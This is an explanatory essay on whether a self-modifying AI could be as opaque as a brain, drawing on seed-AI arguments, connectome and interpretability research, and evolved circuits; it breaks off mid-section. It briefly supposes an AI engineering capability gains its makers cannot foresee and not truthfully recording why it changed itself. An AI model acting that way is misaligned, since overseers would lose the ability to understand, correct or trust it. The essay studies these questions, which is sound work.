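# Could a self-modifying AI be as opaque as the human brain, and could its behaviour still be predicted?

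## What is the argument that a self-modifying AI could be as opaque as a brain?

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own instructions, code, weights or training process. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. An AI agent modifies itself if it retrains its own network on examples it picked, rewrites part of the program it runs in, or even if it only adds a line to its own standing instructions.

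Interest in self-modifying AI comes mostly from worry about recursive self-improvement, which is improvement that also makes the system, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes the usual story about this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026). In that story, greater capability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so, and the improved version could then improve itself again.

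That story assumes the AI would know what to change. Some early accounts of machine intelligence justified this assumption on the grounds that an AI could read its own code, while people cannot read their own neurons. The opposing argument is that code nobody designed, or code that never stops changing, may be about as hard to understand as brain tissue.

### Access, explanation and prediction

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three abilities that a person can have separately.

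Access is the ability to observe and alter a system's parts. Someone who opens the back of a mechanical watch can see every wheel and remove any of them with tweezers, but that access alone does not explain why the watch loses four minutes a day.

Explaining a system's behaviour means describing what its parts do and how they produce that behaviour together. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, uses a car's differential as an example. A differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds on a bend while a single shaft drives both. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears, and an answer that began with quantum fields would be true but unhelpful. Similarly, someone could know everything about a network's weights and the algorithm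 that trained it and still have no idea why it did something unexpected.

Prediction means correctly saying in advance what a system will do, whether or not one can explain why. A dog's owner doesn't need neuroscience to predict that the dog will bark when the postman comes.

Opacity is the degree to which a given observer, with given tools, cannot explain how a system produces its behaviour. The watch is opaque to its owner but clear to a watchmaker. So a claim that an AI is "as opaque as a brain" has to specify the observer. For a self-modifying AI, the two observers are the people who build it and the AI itself, and one may be able to explain its behaviour better than the other.

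Software is obviously easier to read and alter than a brain, but whether it is easier to explain depends on the software. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could have said what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what altering one would do. The engineers of a large trained network can also read and alter every number, but they mostly cannot say what the numbers are for.

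### The seed AI claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-developed statement of the optimistic view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He compared human minds with the minds that engineers might one day build, and argued that humans are badly placed to improve themselves because introspection reaches only the top layers of the mind. A person can remember a birthday party but not the hippocampus storing the memory. People "can think thoughts about thoughts, but not thoughts about individual neurons". They also cannot watch themselves allocate attention or form a concept, let alone adjust how they do it.

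Yudkowsky attributes this to evolution, which "never refactors its code." Refactoring a program means reorganising its structure without changing its behaviour, which programmers do routinely to keep a program workable. Evolution cannot do this because it proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be beneficial on its own. It can therefore almost never make two changes that would help together but do harm separately.

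His example is the genetic code. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter units called codons. There are 64 codons for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Reassigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins. But every gene that already used that codon would start producing the wrong protein, and the organism would survive only if millions of other changes happened across the genome at the same time. An engineer could plan such a switch, but evolution has left the inefficient code in place.

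A seed AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Its designers would start with crude subsystems that together made up a complete mind, then use whatever intelligence that mind showed, however slight, to help develop and reorganise the subsystems. They might also give it a sense for code, comparable to vision. Yudkowsky compares human programmers, who lack this sense, to painters with no visual cortex, painting a picture one pixel at a time.

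The expected benefit is a kind of feedback that he finds nowhere in nature. Human culture has grown at an accelerating rate because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly constant. A seed AI would improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements.

He also argues from parity. If people can build an AI and bring it up to roughly human level, he says, it would be biological chauvinism to insist that the AI could never learn to improve its own source code, since humans would already have solved that programming problem.

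Yudkowsky's claims are more cautious than the paper's reputation suggests. He concedes that a weak AI would understand only small parts of itself, and would have to work on those using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers. He divides the growth of self-understanding into stages. At first, the AI only rearranges code without changing the underlying algorithm, as an optimising compiler does (a compiler turns a programmer's text into machine instructions). Later it can recognise that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose. Then it can connect some internal measure of usefulness to a particular algorithm, and so invent and test new ones. It can connect an abstract idea of intelligence, through its own thinking, to its source code only at the last stage. Even then, he adds, its inventions may not be better than what they replace.

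The 2002 claim is that an AI could come to understand itself well enough to redesign itself if its makers had designed it to be understandable and it was already fairly clever. The claim depends mostly on the condition about design. Yudkowsky would allow artificial evolution to produce parts of the system, for modular subtasks with clear measures of performance. He sees little point in using it more widely because, in his view, people who are building an intelligence have no reason to rely on an unintelligent process of trial and selection, but the field later did rely on one.

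### The opposing argument, in premises

The case against easy self-understanding can be set down as follows.

1. Systems capable enough to matter will come from evolution, training or self-organisation, rather than from line-by-line design.
2. Systems that arise in those ways have no readable design.
3. A system that keeps changing makes any explanation of it go out of date.
4. Therefore a capable self-modifying AI may be as opaque as neural tissue, both to people and to itself.

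The first premise looked contestable in 2002 but now describes ordinary practice. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains the 2025 book's description of AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in repetitive structures. A fairly simple optimisation algorithm then refines them over months as it processes trillions of words. Nobody writes the resulting weights or can read hundreds of billions of them the way an engineer reads a conventional program.

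In future, however, a trained AI that was good enough at programming might write its successor's code by hand, with comments. The premise that the most capable systems will keep coming from processes like training is therefore uncertain, though the record so far supports it.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, illustrates the second premise with a well-known hypothetical example of a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

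The bank has full access to its algorithm, but how much it can learn about the cause depends on the kind of algorithm it bought. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of explicit questions, might let an auditor discover that the program was using the addresses of people who had once lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of artificial evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it is judging applicants by race.

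The example is a thought experiment, and "nearly impossible" is a judgement about the tools of the time. A system can also be understood even if nobody designed it, as physiologists have shown with the heart. Yudkowsky quotes the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compare the study of organisms to reverse engineering, in which an investigator makes sense of many different components by working out what they accomplish together. The lack of a readable design is therefore not enough to show that a system is opaque. The argument also depends on the claim that evolved and trained systems are hard to reverse engineer, which can be tested against evidence from evolved electronic circuits and trained networks.

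The third premise is that if a system changes faster than anyone can study it, any explanation of it will describe a version that no longer exists. Yudkowsky describes a process of this sort, which he calls self-encapsulation, though he does not present it as a problem. Once a seed AI improves one of its components, its human programmers are no longer the sole cause of that component, and he expects such components to accumulate. With each round of changes, the programmers would know less about why the system is built as it is, unless the AI truthfully recorded its reasons.

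However, how quickly an explanation goes out of date depends on what changes. If a system rewrites one module a week, last week's explanation of the other modules is still mostly accurate. Retraining the whole network could change every part of it. Some explanations are also general enough to remain true after many changes, just as an explanation of how differentials work still applies to a new model of car. The premise is strongest when changes are frequent and spread throughout the system.

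The words "and to itself" in the conclusion pose the biggest problem for the seed AI claim. Warwick Business School gives reasons to doubt that a trained system could simply report how it works. When a language model justifies an answer, the justification may sound like an account of its reasoning but have no reliable relation to the computation that produced the answer. People do something similar, which psychologists call confabulation, when they fill gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive.

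An AI that introspects poorly could still open the file that holds its own weights and study them with the tools a human researcher would use. A neuroscientist can study a scan of her own brain, but the scan shows far less than the file does. A self-modifying AI would therefore start with better access to itself than any person has, but the argument gives reasons to doubt that this access would lead to an explanation of how it works.

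### Why editing code looks easy

A related argument starts by asking why changing a program seems so much easier than brain surgery. That difference may not mean that advanced AIs will find it easier to improve themselves than people do.

According to this argument, software is easy to edit because programmers work through layers of abstraction. Assembly language stands in for raw machine instructions, and high-level languages stand in for assembly, so a programmer can express an intention in a few familiar words. The physical material has little to do with it, since rearranging the contents of a memory chip is not obviously simpler than rearranging matter in a skull. On this view, people managed to build those layers because the programs they wanted were much simpler than human thought. A program as complicated as a mind may have no convenient layer to edit.

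The point about physics seems to me the weak part of this

 argument. A computer hands over the exact value of any cell in its memory and accepts a new one in return, which no instrument can do with a living brain. Yudkowsky lists lossless copying and the recording of a program's every step among the things that computer hardware does well. Those are advantages in access, and they would remain however complicated the program became.

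The point about layers is stronger, but it challenges a cruder position than the one in the 2002 paper. Yudkowsky warned against the same inference there, arguing that a real AI would be no more a computer program than a human being is a cell. The complexity that matters would be many levels above the code. He expected designers to organise those upper levels and give the AI a sense for perceiving them. Without designers to do this, his warning counts against easy self-improvement.

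People who think AI can be readable can answer that humans choose a network's architecture and training objective, which are fairly simple even when the finished network is not. But knowing these may not explain much about how the network thinks. Researchers know a good deal about how genes and schooling shape a person, but that knowledge gives them almost no guidance about which connections to alter in an adult's brain to produce a particular change. Other replies concern how quickly developers can copy and test software, which affects the speed of improvement more than opacity.

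### A mind that comes with documentation

Another reply is that minds are not especially hard for themselves to understand. People find a rabbit's brain baffling in many of the same ways as their own. This suggests that brains are hard to understand because evolution patched them together over millions of years and because living tissue is hard to probe. An artificial mind need not have either problem.

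The reply describes a hypothetical mind of this kind. Its engineers have divided it into modules and supplied comments, documentation and, for some parts, mathematical proofs that the code is correct. It may contain black boxes whose inner workings nobody knows, but each has a label stating what the engineers trained it to do, how reliably it seems to do it, and how much the neighbouring modules assume about it. The mind's owner could double the memory set aside for facts, or move the design to faster chips, and could test the change in a new copy before relying on it. A serious fault would probably show, although the reply concedes that a subtle one might not.

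This refutes the idea that no mind could understand itself well enough to improve. It is less effective against the numbered argument, because it rejects the first premise by describing a mind that somebody designed. The two upgrades it mentions, more memory and faster chips, also need very little explanation because they don't change how the mind thinks.

How opaque the AI would be then depends largely on how much of its thinking happens inside the black boxes. Current AI agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, which is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that let the model act as an agent. The scaffold can be tidy and well documented, but the model is a single black box that does most of the thinking. Knowing what the model was trained to do and how it usually behaves would not help anyone redesign it.

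### What follows from opacity

Even if a self-modifying AI were as opaque as a brain, people might still be able to predict what it will do. The idea that a teacher could be largely ignorant of what goes on inside a learning machine, yet predict its behaviour to some extent, dates from 1950, when such machines were little more than a proposal. The qualification was that prediction should work best late in the machine's education, and for machines that grew out of a well-tried design. A system that keeps altering its own design would not fit that second condition well.

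Deep Blue is the opposite case. Its engineers could explain it thoroughly, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that they had to give up predicting its individual moves, because a program whose moves they could have chosen themselves would have played no better than they did. They could still predict, with good reason, that its moves would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore treat transparency and predictability as separate virtues. They compare predictability to the legal rule that judges follow precedent, which lets people write contracts knowing how courts will enforce them.

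People who accept that self-modifying AI will be opaque have drawn two different conclusions about sudden capability gains. A gain is sudden if it is large compared with the earlier trend over the same time or amount of training.

One conclusion is that such gains are harder to foresee. If nobody can explain how a system produces its behaviour, nobody can work out from its parts what a proposed change will add. They have to make the change and measure the result. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that businesses keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and that in mortgage assessment the law can require an explanation that nobody can give. He is writing about mistakes by existing models rather than leaps in ability, so his point supports the conclusion only by analogy.

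The other conclusion is that sudden gains are less likely. An AI that cannot explain how it works cannot plan the coordinated redesigns that, according to Yudkowsky, engineers can make and evolution cannot. It has to try changes and keep the ones that work. If this process is slow, or yields only small improvements, the expected sudden gains may never come.

Whether people can foresee a gain depends on how opaque the AI is to them, but whether the AI can engineer one depends on how opaque it is to itself. An AI with better tools than its makers, or with the sense for code that Yudkowsky imagined, might be fairly readable to itself but unreadable to them. It could then engineer gains that its makers could not foresee.

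## What makes a brain hard to understand, and would software share it?

Living brain tissue is hard to observe and alter, so neuroscientists rarely know what all of its parts are doing. The parts may also work together in a way that has no simple description, in which case even a perfect recording of every cell would be baffling.

An AI stored in a file has no tissue to make it hard to examine, but it could still be organised in a way that is hard to understand. Comparing a self-modifying AI to a brain is fair only if the brain's opacity comes mostly from its organisation rather than its tissue. One way to find out is to check how much researchers could explain when they gained much better access than usual.

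### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 scientists published its connectome, a map of its neurons and all the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, many people hailed the map as a blueprint for how signals flow through the worm's brain, but models based on it bore little resemblance to the activity researchers measured in living worms.

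A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to which and roughly how many synapses they share, but it doesn't reliably show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, how strongly, or how fast.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons switched on in response to light and fluoresced when active, then stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible in the head. They compared the results with a simulation based on the connectome. For the simulation, they estimated from gene activity whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

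The simulation did badly, scoring below 0 on a scale where a perfect model would score 1 and a model that guessed the average response for every pair would score 0. The wiring had some predictive value, since pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. But some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost nothing, and many directly connected pairs showed no response. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the recordings helped, but the agreement was still poor.

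One reason is that neurons can also communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in neurons that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of chemical release, those responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way.

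They then used their measurements to predict which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm, and this worked better than any of the predictions from the wiring. The worms were immobilised and the engineered strain was unusually sluggish, so normal worms may differ somewhat.

A later model from the same laboratory makes the connectome look more useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that could use only the connections in the wiring diagram. Its designers fitted the strengths of those connections to recordings from some worms, then tested the model on others. Because the same stimulation produces different responses in different worms, no model could predict every response exactly. This one matched the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as the worms' responses matched each other. Versions with shuffled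 wiring did much worse, and adding connections that weren't in the diagram didn't help.

It appears, then, that most signals travel along the wires, often through several neurons in a row, and that researchers couldn't work out the connections' strengths from anatomy. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) also combined the worm's wiring with physiological measurements, and closely reproduced the activity of a group of neurons involved in switching between forward and backward movement. The importance of the drifting chemicals is less clear. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the 92% model, told The Transmitter that they might be very important for particular connections even if they carry a small share of the signals.

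So better access led to much better predictions, but explanations have improved less. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, pointed out that researchers can't learn from the fitted model where the causal link between wiring and activity comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the worm that people already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

There is also some doubt about how to divide the worm's nervous system into parts. Explanations of complex machines usually start with a functional decomposition, a description of the machine as parts with separate roles. In *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues compared the worm's network of physical connections with its network of measured signals. The neurons of the pharynx, which the worm uses to feed, form a distinct group in both. Across most of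 the rest of the brain, the groups differ between the two networks. Dividing the nervous system by its wiring would therefore give different parts from dividing it by its signals, even though it has only 302 neurons.

### A fly model that mostly worked

Researchers have had more success with part of the fruit fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated the pathways that detect motion. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

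The researchers knew how the fly's neurons were wired together, but not the neurons' electrical properties or the strength of any synapse. To make the problem manageable, they assumed that neurons of the same type had the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. They then trained the model to detect motion in video clips, using the methods engineers use to train artificial networks. They gave it no recordings of neural activity from flies.

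The trained models agreed well with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the ten best models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types for which experiments had established it. They also identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, known for detecting the direction of motion.

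The model also reproduced the mechanism, so it provides an explanation as well as a prediction. A T4 cell receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a point beside it. If an edge moves in the cell's preferred direction, the excitation arrives first and the cell responds. If the edge moves the other way, the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation.

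The models needed both the correct wiring and training on the task to predict neural activity well. Models with the correct wiring but random cell properties predicted the preferences for light and dark well, but did poorly on direction. Models trained on the task but given only a rough map of which cell types connect to which also predicted neural activity poorly.

Lappalainen and colleagues thought the method worked partly because each neuron connects to few others, which leaves fewer possible ways to do the task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. When they knew which neurons connected but not how strongly, the typical correlation between real and predicted activity was 0.85 for networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 for networks with 80%. When they also had estimates of the strengths, even noisy ones, the correlation was above 0.9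 at every density.

The method probably wouldn't work as well elsewhere in the brain. Scientists already knew that this circuit detects motion, so they knew what to train the model to do. For most brain regions, nobody can specify the task so precisely. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin compared simulations of this kind with recordings from the fly's visual system, and found that cell types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond to similar things. Clandinin told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that such simulations give a sketch of what a brain area does but become unreliable in the details. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, adds that they need information the wiring map doesn't contain. For example, researchers often use a predicted neurotransmitter to infer whether a connection is excitatory, and any mistake carries through to the simulated activity.

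Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much those unknown properties matter in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, then trained a "student" network with identical wiring but different cell properties to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity, because networks with the same wiring can do the same task with different internal activity. However, an abstract for a talk on the work at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) reports that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record.

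It may therefore be possible to predict a brain's activity without recording from all of it. But the teacher was also a simulation, and real neurons may have properties that the student's equations leave out. Even if the student behaves like the teacher, somebody would still have to explain how the student works.

### Why matching the behaviour is not enough

In the fly project, Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task, and the models arrived at different solutions. In one group of models, a certain kind of T4 cell correctly preferred upward motion. In another group it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the group that had the direction backwards, so a researcher who saw only the models' performance would have had little reason to choose between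 them.

A 2026 project called the digital sphinx deliberately took this to an absurd extreme. Its builders connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fruit fly's body. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, and used an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. They trained that network to imitate the movements of real walking flies through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions earn a higher score.

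The sphinx walked very much like a fly, but everything it learned was in the artificial network between the worm's connectome and the legs. The builders didn't train the worm's connections at all, and they argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the connectome and done just as well. So the sphinx's walking doesn't show that worm brains contain a program for walking on legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

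Reproducing a behaviour doesn't explain it by itself, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and a flexible enough learning system will find one of them even if the rest of the model is nonsense. The fly vision model was more informative because it passed the kind of test that the sphinx would have failed. Its makers compared its internal activity with recordings for each cell type, and showed that its predictions got worse when they removed details of the wiring.

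### A chip with nothing hidden

The animal studies all had gaps in their data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested what would happen without any gaps by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. Hobbyists and engineers had already photographed the chip's 3,510 transistors and made a simulation accurate enough to run games. In this simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. They could also check their conclusions, since engineers know exactly how the chip works.

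"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Its first experiment imitated studies of brain damage by removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some removals stopped only one game, because those transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happened to matter for that game. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

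They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found several with a strong relationship, but knew from the chip's design that none of these was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but in the chip these were by-products of the computation.

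Some of the methods gave correct results. One statistical test detected that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results build up, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of which closely tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. A neuroscientist would probably be pleased to find equivalent patterns in a brain, but nobody could work out from them how the chip runs a program.

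A good explanation of the chip is fairly short. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from the registers to a unit that does arithmetic, stores the result and moves to the next instruction. The parts that do this are made of smaller circuits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Computer science undergraduates learn this, but none of Jonas and Kording's analyses recovered it.

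The researchers acknowledge that their test had limits. They used common methods rather than the most advanced ones, and recorded only while the games were starting up. They thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. An engineer with the same access, who suspected the chip contained an adder and knew what adders look like, might have done far better. A chip that a small team designed over a few years is also very different from a brain.

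Even so, the study shows that a system can remain opaque to people who have complete access to it but whose methods work only on its overall behaviour. It also complicates the distinction between tissue and organisation, because the chip's organisation has a simple description that the methods couldn't find. Researchers may fail to explain a brain or an AI because no simple explanation exists or because they don't yet know how to look for one.

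### Is a brain its own simplest description?

The mathematician John von Neumann considered the possibility that there is no simple explanation to find. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that a network of simplified neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He then asked whether the description or the network would be shorter.

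Von Neumann thought that a simple behaviour could be described more briefly than the mechanism that produces it. Recognising a triangle is harder to describe, because the description has to cover triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their outlines, or only suggested by shading. It keeps getting longer, and its boundaries remain vague. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of seeing that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann suggested that in this case a real object might be "the simplest description of itself", so that the shortest possible definition of visual similarity would be the wiring of the visual brain.

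Judging by the fly model, this isn't true of every part of a nervous system. The model's 1.5 million connections follow a local pattern that repeats across 721 columns, and 734 numbers were enough to specify the missing properties. Lappalainen and colleagues could merge the four subtypes of T4 cell into one type, and do the same for T5, without making the predictions worse. But when they merged all the excitatory cell types into one and all the inhibitory types into another, the model did no better than one with random cell properties.

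Motion detection involves doing much the same thing at every point in the visual field, so it was always likely to have a compact description. Image recognition is closer to what von Neumann had in mind than motion detection is. Nobody has written down a complete set of rules for recognising a dog in a photograph, so engineers train networks on examples. The finished weights are the only complete statement of the rule that anyone has. That fits his suggestion but doesn't prove it, since somebody could still find a shorter statement, as engineers could for the chip.

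Von Neumann's suggestion also applies to complete descriptions, and most explanations are incomplete. A physiologist can explain the heart as a pump without describing every muscle cell. So even if a brain or a trained network were its own simplest complete description, people might still usefully explain parts of it, or the whole at a coarse level. Von Neumann still believed that understanding the nervous system would take a new theory, essentially a logical one, although he expected logic to become more like neurology.

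The details that a coarse explanation omits could matter more for a self-modifying AI than for a physiologist. The AI might be able to tell from such an explanation which part of itself to work on, but not which numbers to change.

### Which difficulties carry over to software?

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial neural networks, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he is sometimes struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's. He listed six advantages:

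- He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise, and return later to neurons that haven't changed.
- He has the strength and sign of every connection as well as the wiring.
- Many networks use the same weights for large groups of neurons, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study.
- He can start with random noise and gradually alter it into an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. This helps to separate what the neuron detects from things that merely tend to appear alongside it.
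- He can switch off any neuron or edit individual connections.
- Researchers in different places can study exactly the same network, whereas every animal has a different brain and eventually dies.

He added that he is glad not to have to decide whether each experiment justifies an animal's suffering.

Five of the six advantages are about access, and they remove most of the problems that held back the worm and fly research. Researchers don't have to guess whether a connection in an artificial network is excitatory, or fill in unknown cell properties as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar had to with their student network. The artificial network also has no equivalent of the worm's drifting chemicals, because one artificial neuron can influence another only through the listed connections. An AI agent may also rely on saved notes and outside tools, but its operators can log those.

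Only the advantage of shared weights makes the organisation itself simpler, sometimes much simpler. Olah estimates that the early stages of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. A person could examine 1,000 neurons one at a time. But the benefit depends on the system. Large language models reuse their weights at every position in a text and still have hundreds of billions of them.

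The right parts are hard to find in a trained network, as they are in the brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on the microprocessor study, says that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy as a chip's do. A trained network also comes without a list of its modules, so interpretability researchers have had to look for the meaningful parts themselves.

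In this respect an artificial network might be even worse than a brain. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that long or widespread computations use extra energy in a brain, which favours keeping related activity close together. Brain regions also specialise in fairly consistent ways, so neuroscientists know roughly what the neurons in a given region are likely to be doing. Ordinary training does less to encourage this kind of organisation in a network, although engineers could change the training to encourage it more.

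The lesson of the digital sphinx also applies to software. An explanation of a trained network can't be confirmed just by showing that it gives the same outputs, whether a person or the AI itself proposed it. With software, though, it is easy to change the part the explanation identifies and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. Jonas and Kording's experience with removing transistors suggests that such tests are most informative when the person doing them already has a good idea of what the part might be for.

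Constant change is harder to classify. A connectome captures a brain at a single moment, but brains change with experience. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that this "is what makes a brain a brain" and that it seems odd to leave it out of a model. Olah's list assumes a network that stays the same after training. If an AI keeps retraining itself, explanations of it go out of date, and different research groups can no longer be sure they are studying the same system. But software, unlike a brain, can be copied exactly. If researchers kept a copy from before each change, they could compare the old and new versions number by number.

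## Can people explain programs and circuits produced by artificial evolution?

Artificial evolution can directly test the claim that a system nobody designed has no readable design. Engineers have used it to produce circuits and programs that work well and are small enough for one person to examine completely. If people can't explain even these, they will probably struggle to explain a large AI that arose in a similar way.

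### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design by making random changes and keeping what works. The engineer chooses a way to write any possible design as a string of symbols, and usually starts with a population of random strings. The computer then goes through a cycle:

1. Variation: it makes new strings by copying old ones with a few random changes, and often by joining part of one string to part of another.
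2. Scoring: it builds or runs the design that each string describes, and measures how well the design does the task.
3. Selection: it lets higher-scoring strings contribute more copies to the next generation.
4. Repetition: it starts again with the new population, often for thousands of generations.

The score depends only on what a design does, so a tidy circuit and a tangled one get the same score if they give the same output. A human engineer has to keep a design tidy to work on it, usually by dividing it into parts and limiting how the parts can affect each other. The computer only has to run each candidate and measure the result. Readability would affect the outcome only if the engineer found a way to score it, or if tidy designs happened to do better for some other reason.

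### A circuit that depended on its chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that software can rewire. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation, such as AND, on signals from neighbouring cells and pass on the result. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 grid. A string of 1,800 bits set what the 100 cells did and how they connected.

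The circuit had to tell apart two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz (1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second), each a square wave that switches between a high and a low voltage. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy by letting the circuit time each cycle, but Thompson gave it no clock and no outside components. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' cycles last about 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible.

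Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of strings chosen with a bias towards high scores, and each had about three random changes on average. Thompson worked on something else during the two to three weeks it took to run 5,000 generations.

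The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,100 the output was almost steady for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 it had become a strange-looking wave, mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

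Thompson writes that some of the intermediate waves would seem absurd to a digital designer. Designers treat the cells as logic gates whose output is either 0 or 1, and follow rules that give each cell time to settle into one state before its inputs change. But each gate is made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Thompson's scoring did not enforce the designers' rules, so the evolved circuit could use voltages between those for 0 and 1.

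To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that repeatedly picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value, and left it fixed if the score didn't drop. After this and some checking by eye for very small effects, 32 cells remained unfixed. A few of them had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these badly degraded the circuit's performance, even though the result it computed wasn't sent anywhere. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

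The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to the piece of silicon it ran on. It had evolved at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. When he loaded the same 1,800 bits onto a different region of the chip, the score fell by about 7%. The circuit also performed worse on another, nominally identical chip.

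So the 1,800 bits don't fully describe the circuit. Someone who knew what every bit did would still not know how one piece of silicon differs from another.

### What the circuit's analysts could explain

Thompson and a colleague later returned to the circuit to see how much of it they could explain. They knew that it might not divide into parts with distinct functions. They also wanted to know whether an engineer could trust it to keep working.

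They began by drawing the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The drawing contained several feedback loops, in which a gate's output eventually returns to its own input. According to the drawing, most of these loops would stop changing within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and would not change again until it went low. The remaining loop, which held the output, also stayed constant.

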